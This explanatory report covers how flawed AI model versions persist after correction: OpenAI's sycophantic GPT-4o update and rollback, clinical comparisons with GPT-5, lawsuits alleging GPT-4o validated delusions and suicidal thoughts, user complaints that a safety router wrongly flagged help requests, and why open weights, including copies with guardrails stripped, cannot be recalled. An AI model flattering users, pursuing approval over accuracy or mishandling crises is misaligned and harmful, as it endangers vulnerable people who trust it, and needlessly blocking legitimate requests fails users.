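# How flawed AI model versions stay in use after they have been corrected

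## Correcting AI models by releasing new versions

AI companies often correct a model's faults the way software companies fix bugs. They release a version, learn from its use what is wrong with it, and release a better one. This works only to the extent that people stop using the old version, which they do not always do. Copies may remain on computers the company does not control, or users may like the old version enough to press the company to bring it back.

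### Weights, versions and access

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. They determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Training sets the weights, and after training they form a file that people can copy like any other. Anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model.

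A developer that wants a model to behave differently usually has to train it further, which produces new weights and so a new version. The product name may stay the same through many versions. OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it within a year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An operator can change a model's behavior more quickly, without changing its weights, by editing the system prompt, the written instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation.

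Because the model behind a name can change, developers also sell snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions. Software built on `gpt-4-0613` uses the GPT-4 of 13 June 2023 for as long as OpenAI offers it, whereas software built on `chatgpt-4o-latest` used whichever version OpenAI had most recently put under that label. Researchers also want snapshots. In a *Feature Request* on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asked for a snapshot of GPT-5 whose behaviour would not "change out from under published results".

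How people get access to a model matters as much as which version they use. Most leading developers run their models on servers they own or rent, and give people access through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive replies. These models are called closed because their weights never leave the servers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as examples. People often call such models open source, but strictly most are not, because their developers withhold the training code and data, and some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences. For correcting faults, who has the weights matters much more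 than whether the model is strictly open source.

### The release cycle

OpenAI's account of how it updated GPT-4o is detailed enough to follow from one end of the cycle to the other.

The company first takes a base model that has learned general patterns from a large body of text and puts it through post-training, which has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people and by other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To update a model, engineers test many small changes to this process separately, then combine the promising ones into a single candidate.

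They then test the candidate. In the spring of 2025, they ran it against fixed sets of questions ("offline evaluations"), had experienced staff talk to it, checked its safety, and finally gave it to a small share of real users to see whether they preferred it to the current version (an "A/B test"). Not every test could stop a release. The safety checks that could mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its measurements of deception and false statements mainly to track progress.

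Testing has since improved. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that removes the old model's last reply from recent conversations, has a candidate model write a new one, and uses automated graders to count the bad replies. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rate of a given bad behaviour was typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release, though some errors were much larger. Some faults will still first appear after release, because the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and old conversations may be a poor guide to what people will ask of a new model.

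Developers monitor a model after releasing it, and sometimes they find a fault within days. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had found a rise in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This was a rollback, in which the operator replaces a faulty new version with an earlier one. A rollback is the fastest remedy apart from editing the system prompt. Retraining takes longer but can deal with the cause.

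Last, the new version has to replace the old one, and how quickly this happens varies widely by channel. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can make the switch itself. When it retired its GPT-5.1 models there in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with newer ones. API customers have to move their own software. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, they get at least six months' notice before a generally available model shuts down, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. Some may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. OpenAI set a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, more than three years after its release and long after the company had better models on sale.

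### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable systems and learns from each, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company argued that laboratory research can reveal only so much, because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system. It therefore released models step by step to a widening group. It said it offered its strongest models through its own services and an API so that it could monitor misuse and act on it.

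OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, gives the fullest statement of the case for making AI safer by releasing it. It contrasts two views of progress. If powerful AI arrives in one sudden jump, people can learn little about it from today's systems, and treating those systems with extreme caution is practice for handling it. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2019, when it initially withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of malicious use. If progress is continuous, each system resembles the next closely enough that the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI had since adopted this second view and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It added that deployment also gives people and institutions time to adapt.

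Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, thought the post rewrote the company's history. According to Fortune (2025), he also objected that the post subtly tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Someone who accepts that use reveals faults can still question this burden of proof and ask how much doubt should be enough to hold a model back.

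OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes a more recent version of the argument, with more emphasis on what happens after release. Written after the company paused internal use of a model that misbehaved, it acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. Developers therefore also have to monitor a model closely once it is in use, build in safeguards that can stop it mid-task, and be able to suspend it or return to an earlier version.

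Developers can use what they learn from a faulty model to improve the next one even if the old one stays in use, but this protects the old model's users only if the developer can take that model out of service. OpenAI can do so for the models it hosts, but it gave up that ability for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b when it released their weights in August 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An unusually fast public example of this cycle began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, finishing the next day. In the release notes, OpenAI promised better problem-solving and subtle changes that would make the model more proactive. Users soon noticed that it also flattered them excessively. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews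 with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that one user made fun of this by pitching a cafe that would serve soggy cereal. ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model makes its answers look good to whoever is judging them without improving them. OpenAI found that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

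The cause was how replies were scored during reinforcement learning. A reply's score combines several signals: whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's written statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

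A model can be trained towards flattery even if the primary signal that discourages it stays in place. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. In this invented example, the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The frank reply wins if only the primary signal counts. If the primary signal makes up 60% of the score and the thumbs signal 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64, and training will push the model towards flattery in thousands of similar cases. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each signal. The update also included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and the company's early assessment was that these changes had each looked good in isolation but may have made the model more flattering in combination.

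The offline evaluations looked good because none of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that a competitor, Anthropic, had developed such a test in 2022. The A/B tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they measured much the same approval that the training had just rewarded, and a model that had learned to please would do well on them. Users preferred the candidate, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

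The people who talked to the model at length were less happy, and some expert testers told OpenAI that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and worried more about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI released the model because its quantitative results were good, despite the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The decision came seven weeks after Brundage's complaint and is a fair small-scale example of what he described, because the doubters had to prove their case before the release could be stopped.

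By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the earlier version first, overnight, and paying users got it later on Tuesday. The faulty version had been the default for about four days in a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) compares the company's longer explanation to a good postmortem after a service outage.

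OpenAI could also fix the problem as it would an outage, because it ran every copy of the faulty model. The update was available only in ChatGPT and had not yet reached developers through the API, as Neowin (2025) noted on the day of release, so no other company had built a product on it. Users did not have to uninstall or agree to anything, because their next message went to a different set of weights.

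OpenAI's rollback only undid the latest update. It restored a version from late March, known inside the company as GG, that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly admitted that the last couple of updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose GG over an older version to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. For the following months, the default model had a milder form of the same fault.

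OpenAI released the retrained replacement, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025. This time it scored replies for sycophancy, which the April tests had overlooked, and used the score as a reward signal in training to discourage it. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main GPT-5 chat model scores 0.052 on a test of sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are the company's own measurements, and the traffic figures were preliminary, but the drop is large in both. OpenAI also noted there that system prompts, though easy to change, have less effect than further training, which is why the Sunday-night edit could only be a stopgap.

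Even when use has exposed a fault and a later model has much less of it, the old model can stay in use in two main ways. First, other people may hold copies. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot roll back every copy, so people can keep running the flawed model after a better one is released. Second, user demand can keep even a closed model in service. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 came out. The next day, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) described a great many users as very unhappy to lose it, and OpenAI soon brought it back.

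## What counts as a flawed version, and when it has been corrected

In August 2025, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, which scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as its newly released replacement, GPT-5. Many of the users who had asked for GPT-4o saw nothing wrong with it, and some thought GPT-5 was the faulty one. Who was right depends on what "flawed" and "corrected" mean.

A version is flawed when it repeatedly falls short of a standard somebody can state, in situations its users actually encounter. One bad reply is not enough, because every language model gives some. The standard may be the developer's own rules, good clinical practice or the law, and a version can meet one and fail another. A version is flawed only in particular respects. GPT-4o, for example, could be too eager to agree with people and still be good at mathematics.

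An operator can change how an AI product behaves without changing the model's weights, by editing the system prompt or passing risky conversations to a different model. A model that behaves acceptably in ChatGPT may therefore behave badly in a companion app that runs the same weights with different instructions.

### Fixes, patches, rollbacks and withdrawals

People say that a developer has fixed a model when it has done any of four quite different things.

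The developer may have fixed the fault in a successor model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 against sycophancy but left GPT-4o's weights unchanged, so people still using GPT-4o did not benefit from the fix.

The developer may have patched the version in place, changing what runs behind the same name so that users get the new behaviour without switching. OpenAI patched GPT-5 this way within two months of its release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model of 15 August with its replacement of 3 October. On a test for replies that feed an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, the share that an automated grader found acceptable rose from 0.507 to 0.976. On conversations in which the user showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, it rose from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores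 do not show how often the model failed in ordinary use. Strictly speaking, the October model was a new version, but users got it under the same name. It did very slightly worse on a set of short factual questions, where the rate of false answers rose from 0.49 to 0.52.

A rollback, like the one in April 2025, removes whatever the last update added but cannot give users anything the earlier version lacked.

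Withdrawal, which OpenAI calls retirement, means that a provider stops offering a version. It keeps the provider's users away from the fault without fixing it, and how much they benefit depends on what they use instead. A provider may also withdraw a sound version because it costs too much to run, or withdraw a version from only one channel. For example, after OpenAI announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT in January 2026, outside researchers could still buy access to the model through the API.

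A fault is corrected for a user when the version that answers them meets the standard the old version failed. A better successor lets users get the correction by switching to it, and a patch in place corrects the fault for everyone on the patched service. Neither helps someone who is still using the unpatched old version.

### GPT-4o beside its successor

OpenAI published its most direct comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), on 27 October, while paying users could still choose GPT-4o. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations as desirable or undesirable. In conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October version of GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o (630 replies). It gave 42% fewer on emotional reliance, where a user may be attached to the chatbot at the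 expense of other people (507 replies), and 39% fewer on psychosis, mania and similar emergencies (677 replies).

OpenAI produced these figures from tests that it designed and filled with hard cases. The figures are relative, so a GPT-4o user cannot tell from them how often to expect a bad reply. They also compare GPT-4o with the patched GPT-5 of October, so they don't show how much better the August release was when it first replaced GPT-4o. Still, the clinicians judged the patched GPT-5 better in all three areas, and the gaps are large. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for more than four months after the patched GPT-5 arrived.

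OpenAI had begun moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations from models such as GPT-4o to safer ones. People who stayed with GPT-4o therefore got a correction in those conversations without having to switch models, although GPT-4o itself did not change. This protection depended on how well the system identified sensitive conversations, and it did not cover apps that other companies had built on the API.

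### A successor that is better and worse

Judging whether a fault has been corrected is harder when the new version improves in one way and gets worse in another. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, found this pattern when they tested the complaint that OpenAI's newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy.

The researchers compared GPT-4o with o4-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers, and GPT-5-mini, the smallest GPT-5 model available to free ChatGPT users. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. In each, the user confides a problem, presses for advice, leans on the model emotionally and then raises something new before the conversation settles. The script stayed the same whatever the model replied. Each model went through each ten-turn conversation five times, for a total of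 210 conversations and 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, using a rubric that draws on clinical psychology.

The table gives the average scores and the weight of each quality in the total. The last column gives p, the probability of differences at least this large if the three models were really alike.

| Quality | Weight | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | p |
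|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 15% | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability | 15% | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 10% | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Crisis detection | 30% | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 20% | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | below 0.001 |
| Boundary safety | 10% | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Weighted total | | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

Empathy did not differ significantly between the models. Crisis detection, the ability to recognise that someone is in danger and respond accordingly, improved with each model. Advice safety, which falls when a model gives advice it should leave to a professional, declined.

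Average scores hide a model's worst turns. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm writes in acute distress. GPT-4o's crisis score averaged 3.6 on the second and third turns, well below the 5.0 that the researchers treat as a cause for clinical concern, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o did better in a conversation about panic attacks, scoring 9.68 on advice safety against GPT-5-mini's 7.64. When a user tried to guilt the models into giving unsafe medical advice, the advice scores of all three fell sharply on the second turn, so that fault persisted through two changes of model.

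The weighted total does not settle whether GPT-5-mini is the corrected version, because the difference in totals is not significant and depends on which criteria are judged most important. If crisis detection counted for 20% and advice safety for 30%, instead of the reverse, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini would both score 9.20. The answer is clearer when each fault is considered separately. GPT-5-mini corrected much of GPT-4o's weakness at spotting a crisis, but it gives somewhat riskier advice. Its average advice score of 9.28 is hardly a flaw by the researchers' own threshold, but the decline is worth monitoring.

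A model that does well on average can still, in rare cases, give terrible advice. In a suit filed on 27 October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The study has serious limits, most of which Keeman and Keeman state. They tested GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5, so their results cannot confirm or contradict the findings of OpenAI's clinicians. They did not check the AI judge against human experts, and other researchers have shown that apologetic wording alone can sway such judges. Michael Keeman founded the company that makes the scoring tool. The study used fixed scripts, whereas real users would have reacted to what the model told them. Each script was run only five times per model, so differences in single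 conversations are much weaker evidence than the overall differences. The GPT-4o tested through the API may not have been the version that ChatGPT's users knew, and none of the six scores measures flattery, the fault for which GPT-4o is best known.

### Milder faults and research copies

The rollback of April 2025 reduced the fault in ChatGPT but did not fully correct it, since users were left with a milder form. Successor models also often reduce faults without eliminating them. If GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies about self-harm than GPT-4o, it still gave nearly half as many, in conversations where each one matters. Both models are flawed by a strict clinical standard, and the case for moving people to GPT-5 is that bad replies would be rarer.

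Researchers need old versions with their faults intact. Keeman and Keeman could measure what GPT-4o missed only because OpenAI still sold access to it. The teenager's messages were scripted, so nobody was in danger, and this kind of use should not count as persistence for safety purposes. But the researchers had ordinary commercial API subscriptions, and any company with one could have built a companion app on the same model, so an old version is reserved for research only when the provider limits who can use it.

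### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The courts must now decide whether GPT-4o was legally a defective product. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), though a judge had already let most of a similar case against the companion chatbot Character.AI go ahead. According to a summary by the Raines' lawyers, Edelson (2026), the complaint alleges that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Adam died on 11 April 2025, thirteen days before OpenAI began rolling out the sycophantic update that it soon reversed. If the allegations are true, that update did not cause the fault, and OpenAI returned to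 a version that was probably in use when he died.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November. *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025), by Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups that filed them, names GPT-4o as the product at fault. Some plaintiffs are families of people who died by suicide. Others survived delusions that they blame on the model, and describe involuntary commitment, debt and damaged reputations. Counting the Raine case, five of the eight suits concern deaths, two of them the deaths of minors (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

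In one of the seven lawsuits, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, 23, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). In another, Cedric Lacey is suing over the death of his son Amaurie, 17. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists the features at issue: GPT-4o kept track of past conversations, mirrored users' emotions, followed up in ways that prolonged the exchange, and replied with affection and flattery. The model's admirers value several of these features.

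No court has yet decided whether GPT-4o was defective. In February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases together in San Francisco, where one judge handles their pretrial stages. The plaintiffs' common claim is that the product caused psychological harm by reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

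Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a federal judge declined to pause another suit, over his suicide, while the state courts dealt with her death (Daily Journal, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

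In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI credited GPT-5 with meaningful improvements on emotional reliance, sycophancy and mental health emergencies. Plaintiffs may cite this in court as evidence that a safer model was possible. However, it does not establish that one was possible in May 2024, when GPT-4o came out, and manufacturers often improve products without conceding that the older ones were defective.

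### What users say they gained

The campaign to keep GPT-4o rejects the idea that there was much to correct. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, describes GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, especially for neurodivergent people, and calls the label of sycophancy a mischaracterisation. It cites a community survey of 604 users, in which three quarters said their human relationships had improved and 1% said their social lives had got worse. Among those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapist viewed this positively, and none reported a negative view.

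By May 2026 the survey had 645 respondents, according to the #Keep4o Community (2026). Of those with disabilities, 65% called the model a significant or essential aid. Among respondents with a health condition or disability who had tried an alternative, 95% said other models could not replace it.

Many respondents also experienced OpenAI's safety measure as a fault. In the earlier results, 79% of accessibility users said that automatically switching conversations to other models had made ChatGPT harder or impossible for them to use, and 93% complained that it wrongly treated requests for help as signs of harm. A router that often makes this mistake falls short of a standard that someone can state and clinicians would recognise.

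The survey cannot show how common any of this is. Its respondents volunteered for research that campaigners ran to defend the model, so people who had moved on to GPT-5 had little reason to answer, and those whom GPT-4o had harmed most could not. The movement likens the reported gains in wellbeing to those from antidepressants, but the survey had no comparison group and relied on people's memories of how they had felt before. Even a random sample of this size would have been too small to measure the gravest risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about one person in a sample of 604.

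The reported benefits can still be real, because a model can help most of the people who rely on it and endanger a few. The survey is decent evidence that some people lost something they could not easily replace.

### Who decides that something is a flaw

The developer of a closed model is usually the first to decide whether a version is flawed. It sees more of the model's behaviour than anyone else, and only it can change the weights. But it can miss a fault it is not looking for, as OpenAI did with sycophancy in April 2025. The August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards at launch, and looked badly flawed only after the company wrote new tests for emotional reliance and mental health and ran them on it. The company also has a financial interest in the decision, because an agreeable model keeps customers and a harmful one brings lawsuits.

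Clinicians are better placed to say which replies are dangerous, but they do not always agree. OpenAI's experts agreed with each other on 71–77% of replies, whereas two people guessing at random between two answers would agree about half the time. That is enough agreement to trust a 52% difference over hundreds of replies, but not to settle a dispute about a single reply. Clinicians' priorities also affect the result, as the weights in Keeman and Keeman's total show.

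Users know best whether a model helps them work, write or get through the day, but they are poorly placed to notice what it failed to do in an emergency. Keeman and Keeman point out that a person in crisis is in no position to judge whether the model has recognised the crisis.

Courts are the last to judge whether a version was flawed, and their answer may be the only binding one. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. That test will be awkward to apply because ChatGPT's customers disagree so sharply about what they wanted from it.

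The kind of fault should determine whose judgement counts most. Clinical evidence should outweigh even sincere user satisfaction when a reply can cause serious injury that the user may not foresee. Users should decide whether a model is too chatty or too cold, and a developer's dislike of the old manner does not make it a flaw. Sycophancy belongs with the dangerous faults, even though it looks like a matter of manner, because people enjoy it while it harms them.

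By this standard, the evidence about GPT-4o's sycophancy and handling of crises shows that it was a flawed version. GPT-5 reduced both faults but did not remove them. The disabled users who say the newer models fail them may have found a fault in those models. To find out, somebody would have to test the models with disabled people whom the campaign did not recruit.

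## Why released weights cannot be recalled

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot retire a flawed version that way. To recall it, the developer would have to get back or disable copies that other people already hold.

### What a recall requires

A recall works only if the maker knows who has the product, can reach them, and can disable or replace it.

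Car makers can recall faulty cars fairly well. Governments register cars, so a manufacturer that discovers a faulty brake can find the owners of the affected cars, write to them and have a dealer replace the part free of charge. Some owners ignore the letter, but the manufacturer knows which cars its dealers have repaired and can write again to the other owners.

An automatic software update takes much less work for the owner. A phone regularly contacts its maker's server to check for a newer version of its software. If there is one, the phone downloads it, confirms that it came from the maker and installs it over the old version. A phone that has been off for a month gets the update when it reconnects.

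Developers usually publish weight files on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that stores models for anyone to download. A hub can count downloads, but it cannot track later copying, such as a company putting the file on fifty servers or a student passing it to a friend. In the *Public Safety* chapter of its 2024 report on the risks of open-weight models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration warned that a model and its modified versions can spread without the developer's knowledge, and that modifications may be hard to monitor unless the people who make them upload the results.

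Even a complete list of holders would be of limited use, because the developer has no way to reach the copies to change or disable them. A weight file contains numbers and a short description of how they fit together. It has no code that could contact the developer, check for a newer version or disable the model after a certain date. The program that runs the model often comes from someone else and can work without an internet connection. A developer could release its own program with a built-in update check, but anyone could avoid the check by loading the same numbers into a different program.

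Only whoever holds a copy of released weights can disable or replace it, and they may not want to, or may never hear of a reason to. NTIA concluded that a release of weights, like that of any digital data in the internet age, "cannot feasibly be reversed". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, likewise says that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because people can copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely. Both conclusions are about undoing a release completely, and neither report estimates how many users a partial withdrawal would reach.

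If nobody can undo a release, the developer has the most control just before it. Özcan and colleagues therefore want developers to publish powerful models only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in July 2025 for more safety testing. After the release, other people published hundreds of versions with the safety guardrails deliberately removed.

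### What a developer can still do

A developer that regrets a release can delete the model's page (its repository) from the hub. This stops new downloads from that address and can break software that fetches the model by name. It doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded, or mirrors, which are copies other users have uploaded under their own names. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from its original page, a user who wanted to train it further got an error message and asked for help on Hugging Face's forum (aki0327, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*). The reply pointed to another repository with the same content.

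The developer can also attach a stricter licence to later versions, but people who already have the old version keep its original terms, which are often generous. In October 2022 Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Runway, which had published the model, denied any breach, and Stability AI withdrew the request. In *Legal issue(s)*, the public discussion that julien-c opened on behalf of Hugging Face, a commenter quoted the licence, which grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to reproduce and distribute the model.

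Some licences are stricter. Meta can terminate the licence for its Llama models if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the weights and anything built from them, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*. This is the closest any of these licences comes to a recall, but it was not designed for faulty models, and running an outdated Llama does not in itself break the terms. Meta also has to find the people who do break them, and Özcan and colleagues doubt that such terms are easy to enforce. They cite reports that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

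If the developer publishes a corrected version in the same repository, software that fetches the latest files will pick it up automatically. But careful engineers often set their software to use one exact version of the files so that its behaviour does not change, and offline machines never check for updates. Mirrors do not update when the original does either. When Microsoft published its speech model VibeVoice, it promised to update "this repository" if it learned of undesired behaviour. A copy on Hugging Face still includes that promise, although Microsoft's updates would not change the copy.

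Anyone who has trained the old model further must repeat that work on the new one to benefit from the correction. But people who have the weights can test and repair a model themselves without waiting for the developer. NTIA counted this outside scrutiny and patching among the benefits of open release.

Finally, the developer can ask other companies to drop the old version. Hubs can remove the files, and cloud companies that run the model and sell access to it can switch it off for all their customers at once. The usual legal tool is a copyright complaint, which is weak if the licence allowed sharing. The uploader of *VibeVoice 7B* on Hugging Face relied on the licence and invited any rights holder who read it differently to file a complaint.

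The developer also has to find the copies. A hub can spot exact duplicates by comparing a short digital fingerprint computed from each file, but this method misses compressed copies. People often shrink models by storing each weight less precisely. The resulting copy runs on cheaper hardware and behaves much like the original, but its file has a different fingerprint.

### Five models that stayed available

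In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers whose applications it approved, so at first it knew who had them. By early March somebody had leaked the weights as a torrent, which people download in pieces from one another's computers rather than from a central server. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I.* on 8 March that anyone could now get the model and that Meta was keeping its policy of sharing it with researchers.

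Meta then sent takedown requests to websites. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, its agent asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a project called `llama-dl`, which helped people download the weights. In response to this one notice, GitHub quickly took down the project and all its forks, the copies that other GitHub users had made of it, for a total of 403 repositories. But this removed only a tool for downloading the weights, and people could still get them from each other through the torrent.

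Microsoft released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, on 15 April 2024, according to the model card, Microsoft AI's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024). It withdrew the models within hours because the team had "accidentally missed" the safety testing that Microsoft requires before publication, as Slashdot noted. Several people who had downloaded the model before its removal uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

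Cloud hosts had moved quickly too. OctoAI was already running the largest version, and kept offering it after the withdrawal under the name `mixtral-8x22b-finetuned`. It disclosed this in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, but someone searching its list for the withdrawn model by name would have missed it. Novita AI sells access to the same version under its real name (*microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b*).

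The smallest version spread as a compressed file that fits on an ordinary laptop. Its 7.24 billion weights would take up about 14.5 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. The file on the *wizardlm2* page of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, is 5.4 gigabytes, or about six bits per weight. The page shows more than 308,000 downloads of the withdrawn model family.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because the company had skipped a test, which does not show that the model was flawed. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a clearer case of a harmful model. Its training data contained images of child sexual abuse, and people used the model to make more. On 30 August 2024 LAION, the nonprofit behind the data, announced a new release with more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images removed. This did not change models already trained on the old data. Stanford researcher David Thiel said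 the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

Runway had deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. The model had been the site's most popular image generator, with more than six million downloads in the previous month. Two campaigners had been asking companies why they still hosted it. They thought their questions had prompted the removal, which they called a major triumph in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face told them that it had not removed the model.

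The deletion was only partly effective. Civitai, another hub, still offered the model and hundreds of others derived from it, and said it would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse. The model was also soon back on Hugging Face. The copy in Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* dates from 6 and 7 September, little more than a week after the deletion, and its page later showed 2.36 million downloads. Its uploader described the collection as "legacy deprecated" models. Another user, ZXC172, uploaded an archive copy and warned in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* that the model was several generations out of date. The cloud company DeepInfra also continued to list the model (*stable-diffusion-v1-5*). People could still find the model by searching, although a newcomer following an old guide would now hit a dead link first.

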